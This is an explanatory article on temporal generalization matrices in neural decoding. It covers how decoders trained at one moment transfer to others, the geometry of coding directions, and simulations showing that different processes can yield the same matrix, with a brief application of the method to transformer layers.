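# Temporal Generalization of Decoders: Testing Whether a Neural Code Is Stable or Changes Over Time

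## Training a decoder at one moment and testing it at another

Temporal generalization is a method for analysing recordings of neural activity. An experimenter trains a decoder on data from one moment and tests it on data from other moments. The decoder is a classifier or regression that predicts some variable from a pattern of activity. If it still predicts well at another moment, the activity probably carries the variable in the same format at both times. Neuroscientists have used the method mainly to study perception and memory, but it also works on artificial neural networks.

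Training a decoder at one moment and testing it at another tests whether a neural code stays the same over time, a question that ordinary decoding leaves open. Suppose a monkey sees dots moving in some direction, then has to remember that direction while the screen is blank, until a later test. Experimenters record from many neurons and train a separate decoder for each moment of the delay to predict the remembered direction. *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features* describes an experiment of this kind on the lateral prefrontal cortex. Accuracy stayed roughly level through the whole delay, so the information was present throughout. We would expect level accuracy if the same neurons held the same pattern from start to finish. But we would also expect it if one group of neurons passed the direction to a second group, and the second to a third, because each decoder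 is fitted to whatever pattern is present at its own moment.

Theories of working memory, the brief holding of information for later use, differ on whether the neural code is stable or changes over time. In *Dynamic population coding and its relationship to working memory*, Meyers (2018) describes how early studies of single neurons suggested sustained firing, in which a neuron fires at a raised rate throughout the delay. Later work found populations in which different neurons carry the information at different times. Sustained firing is an example of a stable code, whose format persists so that one decoder works at many times. In a dynamic code, the format changes while the information remains decodable.

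### Decoders and their scores

The input to a decoder is a list of numbers, such as the firing rate of each neuron or the magnetic field at each sensor around the head. With 256 neurons, the list is a vector with 256 entries, or a point in 256-dimensional space. At a given moment, each trial gives one point. If the animal sees cats on some trials and dogs on others, and the two evoke different activity, the points form two clouds, which usually overlap a good deal. The direction from the average of one cloud to the average of the other is the coding direction at that moment.

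A linear decoder computes a single score from the vector *x*, *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*, by multiplying each neuron's activity by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. A score above zero counts as "cat" and a score below zero as "dog". Training chooses *w* and *b* using examples with known labels. Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, pointed out that a neuron further along the pathway could do the same thing by summing suitably weighted inputs. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, give another reason to keep decoders simple. A sufficiently powerful nonlinear decoder could extract even abstract information from the primary visual cortex, so its success would reveal little about the form in which that area holds the information. However, a linear decoder's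 weights need not line up with the coding direction. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, explain that a decoder may put weight on a sensor only because that sensor helps to cancel noise from eye blinks or heartbeats.

A decoder with hundreds of weights can fit chance features of the trials it was trained on, so the experimenter has to score it on other trials. This is usually done by cross-validation, in which one divides the trials into, say, five groups, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each group has been tested once. How to divide the trials depends on the question. In the tutorial by Grootswagers and colleagues, the decoder has to tell animate from inanimate objects. If pictures of the same car appear in both the training and the test trials, it can succeed by learning what that car looks like, so they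 recommend holding out all the trials of one object at a time. They also show that without any cross-validation, the decoder scores above chance even before the picture appears, which makes the period before the stimulus a convenient check on the whole analysis.

Accuracy is the percentage of trials that a decoder labels correctly. Chance is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% for two equally frequent classes and about 2.4% for 42. A drift in the general level of activity can lower accuracy even if the decoder's scores separate the classes as well as before. This matters little when training and testing happen at the same moment, but a great deal when they don't. Suppose a decoder labels a trial "cat" if its score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. It gives three cat trials the scores 5, 3 and 1 and three dog trials the scores 2, −2 and −4, so it labels five of the six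 correctly. If drift raises all six scores by 6 at a later moment, the decoder labels every trial "cat" and accuracy falls to 50%, although the cat trials outscore the dog trials exactly as they did before.

For this reason, King and Dehaene prefer the area under the curve (AUC), which depends only on the ranking of the scores. It is the probability that the decoder scores a random case of one class above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance level. In the example, the cat scores higher in eight of the nine cat-dog pairs both before and after the drift, which gives an AUC of 8/9, or 0.89, each time. If all the scores change sign, the AUC drops to 1/9, or 0.11, because the decoder still separates cats from dogs but ranks them in the wrong order.

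### Filling the matrix

*Dynamic Population Coding of Category Information in Inferior Temporal and Prefrontal Cortex* (Meyers, Freedman and colleagues, 2008) analysed an experiment that illustrates the procedure. Two macaques saw a picture that blended cat and dog prototypes in varying proportions. The picture stayed on for 600 milliseconds, and after a one-second delay the monkeys judged whether a second picture belonged to the same category.

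Meyers and colleagues aligned all trials to the onset of the first picture and counted each neuron's spikes in windows 150 milliseconds wide, with a new window starting every 50 milliseconds. Within a window, each trial is a vector with one spike count per neuron. They set some trials aside and trained a decoder on the rest, using activity from a single window. They then froze the decoder's weights and tested it on the held-out trials, both at the window it was trained on and at every other window. The scores fill one row of a table, and repeating the process with a new decoder for each window fills the other rows.

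The finished table is called the temporal generalization matrix. In King and Dehaene's convention, the vertical axis is training time and the horizontal axis is testing time, so each row shows how well one fixed decoder does throughout the trial. The scores on the diagonal, where the two times are the same, reproduce the ordinary decoding curve, so only the off-diagonal scores add new information. The tutorial's recordings run from 100 milliseconds before the picture to 600 after it at 200 samples a second, which makes about 140 time slices and close to 20,000 cells. With so many cells, some will pass a threshold by chance, so experimenters commonly test for patches of high scores that are larger than shuffled data would produce.

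Several details of the procedure affect what the matrix can show.

Off-diagonal cells need held-out trials even though their test data come from a different time than the training data. Activity within a single trial fluctuates slowly for reasons unrelated to the stimulus, so two moments of the same trial resemble each other, and this resemblance could raise a decoder's accuracy if it were tested on the trials it was trained on. *Temporal stability of stimulus representation increases along rodent visual cortical hierarchies* used only held-out trials for testing at every time lag to exclude this.

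Wide, overlapping time slices and filtering can both make a code that changes within a few tens of milliseconds look steadier than it is. Slices of 150 milliseconds that start 50 milliseconds apart share two thirds of their length, so some transfer between neighbours is guaranteed. When Grootswagers and colleagues filtered out frequencies above 30 hertz from a simulated signal, the signal became detectable 40 milliseconds before its true onset.

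The neurons in a decoded population may not all have been recorded together. Meyers and colleagues had recorded most of their neurons in separate sessions, so they assembled artificial populations of 256 neurons by combining trials on which the animals had seen the same picture, and repeated the draw 50 times. This discards any fluctuations that the neurons would have shared on a given trial. They judged that comparisons between times would probably still hold, even if the absolute scores did not. Their classifier assigned each trial to the category whose average pattern correlated best with it. This is useful for comparing times because a correlation does not change when all firing rates rise by the same amount or factor.

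### Reading the matrix

The following matrix contains invented AUC scores for five slices of a trial.

| Trained at | Tested at 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms | 600 ms | 900 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 200 ms | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 300 ms | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 600 ms | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 900 ms | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

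The scores off the diagonal show that something changes during the trial, which can't be seen from the diagonal alone because its scores stay level at about 0.85. In the lower right corner, decoders trained at 600 and 900 milliseconds work equally well at both times. With more time slices, this corner would become a square of high scores, which researchers usually read as a stable code.

A decoder trained at 200 milliseconds may work only close to 200 milliseconds. If decoders trained at other times are equally specific, plotting their scores by training time and testing time produces a diagonal band. Researchers usually interpret this band as a dynamic code, in which different patterns of activity follow one another, each lasting about as long as the band is wide. High scores can also reappear far from the diagonal after a gap, which suggests that an earlier pattern has come back.

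Between 100 and 300 milliseconds, the scores are far below 0.5. A decoder that finds no usable signal scores near 0.5, so an AUC of 0.15 means that the decoder consistently ranks the trials in the wrong order. A patch of such low scores usually indicates a reversal, in which the coding direction has flipped sign.

In real matrices, the off-diagonal scores are most often above chance but lower than the diagonal ones, so deciding whether the code has changed takes a rule. A low off-diagonal score is weak evidence by itself, because the test slice may be too noisy for any decoder to do well there, or the training slice may be so noisy that its decoder does badly everywhere. *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates* calls a pair of times dynamic only if the score across them is significantly below both of the corresponding diagonal scores. Degutis, Weber and colleagues (2025), in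 *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction*, apply the same rule to brain scans of people holding an orientation in memory. Even a pattern that meets this rule may have more than one explanation, since the simulations in *Temporal evolution of Neural Codes* show that different processes can produce the same matrix.

The procedure can also compare experimental conditions, by training all the decoders on trials of one condition and testing them on trials of another. If a stage of processing occurs earlier in the second condition, the high scores for that stage shift away from the diagonal by the amount of time gained.

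### From reaction times to matrices

In the nineteenth century, before anyone could record activity from a working brain, the Dutch ophthalmologist Franciscus Donders proposed to infer the stages of mental work by comparing people's response times under different conditions. Psychologists refined this method, known as "mental chronometry", over the following century. But as King and Dehaene observe, response times cannot fully distinguish operations that run one after another from those that run at the same time, or discrete steps from a cascade of overlapping ones. They present decoding across time as a more direct approach to the same problem.

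The technique came out of work on neurons in the 2000s. Hung and colleagues recorded from more than 300 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to objects, and decoded the category of a picture from slices of activity as short as 12.5 milliseconds. They trained and tested at the same latency, which gives only the diagonal of the matrix of training times against testing times. Soon afterwards, Nikolić, Singer and colleagues, in *Temporal dynamics of information content carried by neurons*, asked whether the same activity identifies a stimulus early and late. They showed cats flashed letters and compared decoders whose weights could differ from moment to moment with a decoder that had to use one set of weights for 300 milliseconds. Meyers and colleagues published full matrices in 2008. Nikolić, Häusler and colleagues (2009), in *Distributed Fading Memory for Stimulus Properties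 in the Primary Visual Cortex*, reported that decoders fell to chance outside their training interval and that one of them did worse than chance.

Interest in codes that change over time also came from studies of smell in locusts, where, according to the review *'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex*, an odour sets off a series of different activity patterns. For some years the analysis had no settled name. *The neural decoding toolbox*, which describes a software package, uses the term "temporal cross-training matrix", while *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex* uses "cross-temporal" classification. The 2014 article by King and Dehaene described the method in general terms and named it "temporal generalization". It presented nine matrices from earlier experiments on neurons and human brain activity alongside simulated patterns.

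### Layers and token positions in place of time

The same analysis can be applied to transformers, the networks behind current language models, with layers or token positions as the axes instead of milliseconds. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of fixed length, called the residual stream, for each token's position in the sequence. Each layer, of which there are often several dozen, adds something to the vector at every position, drawing partly on the vectors at earlier positions. A decoder applied to these internal activations is called a probe. Because the residual stream has the same length at every layer, a researcher can train a probe on the activations after layer 10 and test it on those after layer 20. This is cross-layer transfer, and doing it for all pairs of layers fills a square table like the one above. The researcher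 can also fix the layer and train and test the probe at different token positions. In both cases, held-out texts replace held-out trials. Layers are successive steps in the processing of a token, while positions follow the order of the text.

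## The geometry that decides whether a decoder transfers

A decoder trained at one moment works at another to the extent that the coding directions at the two moments point the same way. If the noise is simple enough, a short formula predicts every cell of the temporal generalization matrix from the angle between the two directions and the strength of the signal. The formula also applies to two layers of a transformer or two token positions, because it depends only on clouds of points and the distances between them.

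### From an angle to an AUC

For two classes, cats and dogs, let *D*(*t*) be the vector from the average response to dogs to the average response to cats at time *t*. It points along the coding direction, and its length |*D*(*t*)| is the distance between the two averages. Single trials scatter around their class average. We assume for now that this scatter is Gaussian and independent across neurons, with the same standard deviation *s* for each neuron, so each class forms a round cloud.

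With unlimited training data, the best linear decoder for two equally round clouds has weights that point along *D*(*t*). Weights of the same length pointing in any other direction would pick up as much noise but less of the difference between the averages.

Now freeze these weights and apply them at another time, *t′*. The class averages there differ by *D*(*t′*), so the average cat scores higher than the average dog by

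*D*(*t*) · *D*(*t′*) = |*D*(*t*)| |*D*(*t′*)| cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the two vectors. The scores within a class also vary from trial to trial. Each neuron contributes its noise multiplied by its weight, and since independent variances add up, the standard deviation of the score is *s* |*D*(*t*)|. Dividing the gap by this standard deviation gives

*d′* = |*D*(*t′*)| cos *θ* / *s*.

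The quantity *d′* ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, measures the distance between two classes in standard deviations. It doesn't depend on the length of *D*(*t*), because doubling all the weights doubles both the gap between the classes and the noise.

To get from *d′* to the AUC, draw one cat trial and one dog trial at random and subtract the dog's score from the cat's. In units of the score's standard deviation, the difference has a mean of *d′* and a standard deviation of √2, since it contains the noise of two trials. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

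AUC = Φ(*d′*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Thompson (2026), in *How Much Data is Enough?*, uses the same expression for the diagnosis of disease from brain scans, where the training and test data have the same distribution.

Suppose the averages are two standard deviations apart at the training time, so |*D*(*t*)| = 2*s*. The table shows the predicted scores for several scenarios at the test time.

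| Change between training and testing | *d′* across the two times | AUC across the two times | AUC of a new decoder trained at the testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 60 degrees | 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Reversal | −2 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Signal halves, no rotation | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A rotation by 60 degrees and a halving of the signal both lower the score to 0.76, so the score alone can't show which happened. The last column separates the two cases. After the rotation, a new decoder would reach 0.92, so the old one is missing available information, whereas after the halving a new decoder would do no better than the old one. An off-diagonal score therefore has to be compared with the diagonal score at the testing time, because comparing it only with the one at the training time would make any fading signal look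 like a changing code.

Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, estimated the angle more directly, without training a classifier. They split the trials randomly into two halves and, within each half, computed the difference between the average responses to each pair of remembered locations. Then they correlated the differences from one half at time *t* with those from the other half at time *t′*. A correlation across neurons is the cosine of the angle between two vectors after subtracting each vector's own mean, so this approximates cos *θ*. If they had used the same trials twice, the correlation on the diagonal would have been 1 by construction. Noise in the averages still pulls the estimate below the true cosine, so here too the off-diagonal values have to be compared with the diagonal ones.

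The formula contains no term for the midpoint between the two classes, so a drift common to both leaves the AUC unchanged. If the drift is at right angles to the decoder's weights, it doesn't affect accuracy either. A population's overall state can therefore change a good deal while its code stays constant. *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory* (Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar pattern in human EEG, where the brain's response differed between two moments of a memory delay but the coding scheme for the remembered orientation did not.

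### When neurons share their noise

Real neurons and sensors do not vary independently. Let Σ be the noise covariance matrix, which lists each neuron's noise variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neurons elsewhere. The best weights are then *w* = Σ⁻¹*D*(*t*), which, as Thompson explains, gives more influence to differences along reliable directions than along noisy ones. The gap between the average scores at *t′* is *w*ᵀ*D*(*t′*), and their standard deviation is √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*). If Σ is the same at both times, substituting the weights gives

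*d′* = *D*(*t*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *D*(*t′*) / √(*D*(*t*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *D*(*t*)).

When the noise is independent and equal in size, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ is the same as dividing by *s*², and the expression reduces to the earlier one. On the diagonal, where *t* = *t′*, the general expression becomes the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far apart two classes are relative to their noise. If the noise also changes between the two times, the weights still use Σ from the training time, but the standard deviation of the scores has to use Σ from the test time. *Weight Vector Tuning and Asymptotic Analysis of Binary Linear Classifiers* (2021) gives the corresponding error rate for any set of weights, including when the two classes have different noise.

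One way to picture the effect of Σ⁻¹ is to stretch and squeeze the activity space until the noise clouds become round. The simple formula then applies again, but with lengths and angles measured in the stretched space. These can differ a lot from those in the original space.

A two-neuron example shows how much this matters. Suppose both neurons have noise of standard deviation *s*, with a correlation of 0.6. At time *t*, only the first neuron distinguishes the classes, firing 2*s* more for cats. The best decoder gives it a weight of 1 and gives the second neuron a weight of −0.6, since subtracting the second neuron's activity removes some of the shared noise. This raises the AUC from 0.92, using the first neuron alone, to 0.96. At time *t′*, only the second neuron distinguishes the classes, firing 2*s* more for cats. The decoder still subtracts this neuron's activity, so it tends to give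 cats lower scores. Its *d′* is −1.5 and its AUC is 0.14, well below the chance level of 0.50, even though the two coding directions are at right angles.

The matrix would show a patch far below chance, although neither neuron ever fired more for dogs. A decoder whose weights ignored the correlation would score 0.92 at *t* and 0.50 at *t′*. It would be less sensitive, but its scores would be easier to interpret. This problem hardly arises in populations assembled from separate recording sessions, such as those of Meyers and colleagues, because neurons recorded on different days share no trial-to-trial noise. It is more serious in EEG and MEG, where neighbouring sensors pick up the same sources.

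Comparing the weights of two decoders is therefore a poor way to tell whether the code has changed. In their tutorial, Grootswagers and colleagues recommend first converting the weights into activity patterns by multiplying them by the covariance of the data. In the example, this turns the weights 1 and −0.6 into a pattern that correctly has a value of zero for the second neuron. The patterns are only as reliable as the weights, and they advise caution when decoding performance is low.

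In *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex*, Adibi, McDonald and colleagues (2014) recorded from the part of the rat cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They vibrated the whiskers of anaesthetised rats at twelve amplitudes, either from rest or after a quarter of a second of steady vibration to which the neurons adapted. Adaptation altered the responses and their correlations but caused little systematic change in the direction of the signal relative to the noise, so a decoder fitted to the unadapted state also worked well in the adapted states. The decoder transferred between states of adaptation rather than moments of a trial, but the same geometry applies.

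### A code that is both stable and dynamic

So far the coding direction has either stayed the same or changed as a whole. It can also do some of each. Go back to independent noise and let

*D*(*t*) = *F* + *G*(*t*),

where *F* is the same at every moment and *G*(*t*) is different at every moment. Let each part have length √2 *s*, and let *G*(*t*) be at right angles to *F* and to its own values at all other times. A space with hundreds of dimensions has plenty of room for this.

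By Pythagoras, *D*(*t*) has length 2*s* at every time, so every diagonal score is 0.92. For two different times, the products involving *G* are zero, so *D*(*t*) · *D*(*t′*) = |*F*|² = 2*s*². The cosine is therefore 2*s*²/4*s*² = 1/2, and every off-diagonal score is 0.76, however far apart the two times are. The matrix has a bright diagonal and a uniform level above chance everywhere else.

A single decoder trained on trials pooled from all the times has weights that point along *F*, because the changing parts average out over many moments. At any one time, its *d′* is |*F*|/*s* = √2 and its AUC is Φ(1), or 0.84. It does better at every moment than a decoder trained at another moment, because that decoder has also learned a *G* that no longer applies. It does worse than a decoder trained at the same moment it is tested, which can also use the current *G*.

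The code in this example is both dynamic and stable. It meets the usual test for a dynamic code because the off-diagonal scores lie well below both of the matching diagonal scores. It is also what people mean by a stable code, because one fixed decoder works throughout. Evidence for one description is therefore not evidence against the other. It is more useful to ask how much of the signal lies in the part that stays fixed, which in this example is half of the squared length of *D*(*t*).

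The line along *F* is a simple case of a stable subspace, a set of directions in which the information keeps its format even though other parts of the activity change. One direction can be enough for two classes, but preserving the circular arrangement of eight remembered locations takes at least a plane. *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing* (Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports a low-dimensional stable subspace in the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys, found with an optimisation algorithm.

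A stable subspace matters because other brain areas can recover the memory by summing their inputs with fixed weights along *F*. The review *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* points out that if the code were mainly dynamic, an area receiving the signals would have to track how every neuron's preferences changed during the delay. Theorists have made the same argument about much slower changes. According to *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, neurons in the posterior parietal cortex keep changing their relation to behaviour over many days, but a consistent readout is still possible if the changes happen at right angles to the coding dimensions, in what theorists call a "null coding space".

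The right-angle condition is essential because if *G*(*t*) had a component along *F* that varied over time, the fixed decoder's score would rise and fall with it, and a large enough negative component would reverse the ranking. Averaging the decoder's performance over the pooled times can hide such failures, because a decoder that does well at most times may fail at a few. Scoring the pooled decoder separately at each time shows whether it works at all of them.

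### Seven patterns

King and Dehaene simulated seven ways brain activity might unfold and computed the matrix for each. The simulations use "generators", sources that each produce their own pattern of activity. If the patterns of different generators are at right angles, the main shapes of the matrices follow from the formula with almost no further calculation.

| Pattern | Activity of the generators | Shape of the matrix |
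|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Three generators are active at three separate times | Three separate squares along the diagonal |
| Sustained | One generator stays active | One large square |
| Chain | Generators follow one another | A band along the diagonal |
| Reactivated | An earlier generator becomes active again | Extra patches far from the diagonal |
| Oscillating | The signal of one generator changes sign repeatedly | Patches above and below chance |
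| Ramping | One generator gradually becomes stronger | A square that is not quite symmetric |
| Jittered | The onset varies from trial to trial | Blurring in both directions |

In the sustained case, *D*(*t*) is constant, so every decoder reaches the same score at every time. In the isolated case, *D*(*t*) is zero between the bursts of activity, so no decoder can work then. A decoder trained during one burst also fails during the next, because the two generators' patterns are orthogonal.

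In a chain, by contrast, each generator takes over as the previous one fades. When two generators contribute equally, *D*(*t*) points halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each. If its length stays at 2*s*, a decoder trained on the first generator alone still reaches 0.84 then, and falls to 0.50 once the second has taken over completely. The width of the band therefore depends on how long each generator lasts and how much it overlaps with its neighbours.

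Reactivation brings *D*(*t*) back to an earlier direction, so the angle returns to zero and the decoder works again. The angle between *D* at two times is the same whichever time came first, so the patch of successful decoding appears on both sides of the diagonal.

Oscillation comes in two forms that are easy to tell apart. If a single generator swings between +2*s* and −2*s*, a decoder trained at a peak scores 0.92 at the next peak and 0.08 at the trough between them. There is no signal at each zero crossing, so even the diagonal drops to 0.50 there. If a second generator swings a quarter of a cycle behind the first, *D*(*t*) rotates while keeping its length. The diagonal then stays at 0.92, and the off-diagonal scores form stripes parallel to it, falling to 0.08 at a lag of half a cycle.

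For a ramping signal, the formula predicts better transfer from weak to strong than from strong to weak, the opposite of what King and Dehaene write. Suppose the signal grows from *s* early in the trial to 2*s* late in the trial without rotating. Only the strength at the testing time enters the formula, so a decoder trained early scores 0.92 when tested late, and one trained late scores 0.76 when tested early.

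Limited training data reduces this asymmetry but does not remove it. With *n* trials per class, the measured difference between the class averages has an error variance of 2*s*²/*n* for each neuron. These errors lengthen the weight vector in directions that don't help separate the classes, which harms decoding proportionally more when the signal is weak. The predicted AUCs for 100 neurons and 100 trials per class are as follows.

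| Trained on | Tested on weak signal | Tested on strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Strong signal | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Training on the strong signal helps if the test data are held fixed, since 0.72 is better than 0.66. That may be the intuition behind King and Dehaene's description. But the asymmetry of the matrix is the difference between 0.79 and 0.72, which favors training on the weak signal.

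Simulations support the formula. In *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019) created pairs of artificial brain scans with identical underlying patterns but different amounts of noise, with 16 trials per condition. Two common linear classifiers both transferred better from the noisier dataset to the cleaner one, by more than 10% when the difference in noise was large. The asymmetry disappeared when the noise was equal. The simulations also produced an asymmetry at equal noise when the informative locations in one dataset were a subset of those in the other, with better transfer from the smaller set to the larger. The formula predicts this too, because the angle is the same in both directions but the larger set has the longer *D*. Researchers had sometimes explained such asymmetries in cognitive terms. For example, Eger and colleagues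 found that decoders of number transferred from digits to dots but not from dots to digits, and took this as support for a particular model of how neurons represent number.

In the table above, both off-diagonal scores lie between the two diagonal scores. A change in strength alone would not push the score across two times below both diagonal scores, so it makes sense to call a code dynamic only when that happens. To estimate the angle itself, one can convert each AUC to *d′* by inverting Φ and multiplying by √2, then divide the product of the two off-diagonal values by the product of the two diagonal values. Under the assumptions made here, the strengths and the training errors cancel, leaving cos² *θ*. For the four scores in the table, the result is 1 apart from rounding, which correctly indicates no rotation.

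Jitter is variation in timing across trials, not a property of the code. If a process starts earlier on some trials than on others, the activity at a fixed time after the stimulus is a mixture of different stages, and *D*(*t*) is the average over them. Suppose that at one moment half the trials are in the first stage of a chain and half are in the second, with each stage producing a difference of length 2*s*. The average points halfway between the two and has length √2 *s*. A decoder trained at that moment scores 0.84 on its own diagonal, down from 0.92, and it also scores 0.84 at times when all trials are in the first stage or all are in the second, so the band becomes dimmer and wider. Exactly the same scores would result if both generators were active at half strength on every trial.

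## Simulations: different processes that give the same matrix

If we know how a signal evolves, we can calculate its temporal generalization matrix. Experimenters instead have the matrix and want to infer the process that produced it. With simple noise, two processes with the same signal strength and the same angles between coding directions give the same matrix, even if they differ in other ways.

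*Temporal evolution of Neural Codes* uses simulations to study this ambiguity and describes two pairs of processes that are easy to confuse. One pair is sparse activity, in which a few units carry the information, and distributed activity, in which many do. The other is scaling, in which the same units respond more strongly, and recruitment, in which new units start responding.

### Sparse or distributed, scaling or recruitment

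Suppose one neuron out of 100 fires 2*s* more for cats than for dogs and the other 99 respond equally to both, where *s* is the standard deviation of each neuron's independent noise. In a second population, all 100 neurons fire 0.2*s* more for cats. The class averages are 2*s* apart in both populations, since √(100 × 0.2²) = 2. If both codes are stable, both matrices are uniform squares with an AUC of 0.92.

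The same is true of codes that change. We can rotate the activity space so that one neuron's axis becomes an even mixture of a hundred neurons' axes, and a rotation preserves all lengths and angles. So if the noise is independent across neurons and equal in size, we can't tell sparse from distributed activity even with a perfectly measured matrix.

Scaling and recruitment give different matrices in principle, but the difference can vanish when decoding is close to perfect. Suppose 50 neurons carry the signal early in the trial. Later, either the difference between their class averages grows by a factor of √2, or another 50 neurons with the same difference join them. Both changes strengthen the signal equally, but recruitment also rotates the coding direction by 45 degrees. The table gives the predicted AUCs for a strong signal, with class averages 4*s* apart early on, and a weak one, with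 averages *s* apart.

| Trained and tested | Strong, scaling | Strong, recruitment | Weak, scaling | Weak, recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, early | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Late, late | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Early, late | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Late, early | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

With the weak signal, the early decoder does better at later times only under scaling, because under the other process it has no weights on the new neurons. With the strong signal, every score is at least 0.98, so either process would look like a stable code. *Temporal evolution of Neural Codes* warns that a representation can keep changing while decoders generalize well, and this is one way that can happen.

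The paper proposes two more measures based on the decoders' weights. The rotation angle θ is calculated from the cosine similarity between decoders trained at different times. The feature density α shows whether many features or only a few contribute to a decoder. In the example above, scaling changes neither measure, whereas recruitment gives an angle of 45 degrees and doubles the number of contributing neurons. Density would also distinguish the single informative neuron from the hundred weakly informative ones.

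But the density of the weights depends on the features. In MEG, one small patch of cortex affects many sensors, so a sparse process in the brain can produce dense weights. Many researchers also compress the data into principal components before decoding, as Grootswagers and colleagues do by default in their tutorial, and each weight then applies to a mixture of sensors.

Limited data inflate the angle between decoders' weights. With 100 neurons, 100 training trials per class and averages 2*s* apart, two decoders trained on separate trials from the same moment have weights about 48 degrees apart, although the code is identical. An angle between two moments therefore means little until we compare it with the angle between decoders trained on separate, equally large sets of trials from one moment.

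### When the noise changes and the signal does not

Even with unlimited data, the decoder's weights can rotate while the signal stays the same if the noise correlations change. Suppose now that only the first neuron in the earlier pair distinguishes cats from dogs throughout the trial, and that the pair's noise correlation changes from 0.6 to −0.6. The best early decoder still has weights of 1 and −0.6, but the best late decoder has weights of 1 and 0.6.

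These two weight vectors are 62 degrees apart. Each decoder has an AUC of 0.96 at its own time and 0.84 at the other. The coding direction is the same at both times, even though the angle and the drop in AUC suggest that it moved.

The angle, at least, is easy to correct by converting the weights into activity patterns, as before. In the example, the angle between the two patterns is zero. Researchers call this conversion the Haufe transformation, after *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* applies it before measuring how the representation of value rotates over time in a macaque and in an artificial agent.

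Researchers who want to detect reversals also have to keep the signs of these patterns, since a pattern and its exact opposite have the same magnitudes. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the magnitudes, because arbitrary factors such as the class labels can affect the signs. That is reasonable for its purpose of comparing how strongly different brain regions are engaged.

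The reviewers of *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates* raised a related objection to its MEG analysis. The manuscript had argued that since decoders did not generalize over time, several codes must have become active in sequence. The reviewers replied that MEG always measures a mixture of many sources, so a decoder could fail to generalize even when one source is stable, because the sources around it are changing. If those other sources carry no information about the stimulus, the case matches the two-neuron example, and the Haufe transformation helps. If they do, the coding direction at the sensors really changes, even though one source keeps a stable code. To find that source, researchers would have to separate the signals or record closer to where they arise.

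Even an accurate estimate of the coding direction doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. Vidaurre (2024), in *A generative model of electrophysiological brain responses to stimulation*, simulated 32-channel EEG and MEG recordings to compare two ways a stimulus might affect brain rhythms. The stimulus might shift the phase of an ongoing oscillation to a value that depends on the stimulus, or it might add a new oscillation with a stimulus-specific phase and leave the ongoing one unchanged.

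Both versions gave matrices like those from people looking at pictures, with a narrow diagonal that later becomes wider and weaker. Both looked realistic only when they also included a slower response locked to the phase of the oscillation. Vidaurre reports no numerical measure of how well the matrices match, so the comparison shows that either mechanism is plausible, but not that they fit equally well.

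A reset oscillation and an added one are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same average response, and a linear decoder that uses the signal at a single moment relies on differences between average responses. Measuring power on single trials might help, since an added oscillation increases the total power while a pure phase reset does not.

### Variable timing

Averaging also hides variation in timing, which can make a chain of brief stages look like a lasting state. Suppose a process runs through stages whose patterns are at right angles to each other. The stages average 100 milliseconds, and their lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. These variations accumulate, so the onset of the fifth stage has a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and that of the seventeenth has a standard deviation of 200.

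Jitter makes the coding direction at each moment an average over several stages, so the directions at nearby moments become more alike. If the timing has a standard deviation of σ, the cosine between the coding directions at two moments separated by Δ is roughly exp(−Δ²/4σ²). For moments 200 milliseconds apart, the cosine rises from 0.37 around the fifth stage to 0.78 around the seventeenth, whereas without jitter it would stay at zero. The diagonal band therefore widens as the trial goes on, even though the later stages last no longer than the earlier ones.

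In *Temporally Unconstrained Decoding Reveals Consistent but Time-Varying Stages of Stimulus Processing*, Vidaurre, Myers and colleagues (2018) simulated this kind of process with 200 two-second trials. In each trial, 20 channels represented the colour of a stimulus through a sequence of five states, each using four channels. All trials started in the first state, but the timing of each later transition varied more across trials than the one before. The matrix was sharp at first and then blurred, as if the activity were becoming more persistent. When they grouped the decoders by the similarity of their weights, they got more than five groups, so the variable timing also made the sequence seem to have more states than it did.

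Their simulation doesn't isolate jitter completely. They describe the states as equally long throughout the trial, but the average durations they list grow from 0.2 seconds for the first state to 0.6 for the last. Some of the widening therefore reflects activity that lasted longer.

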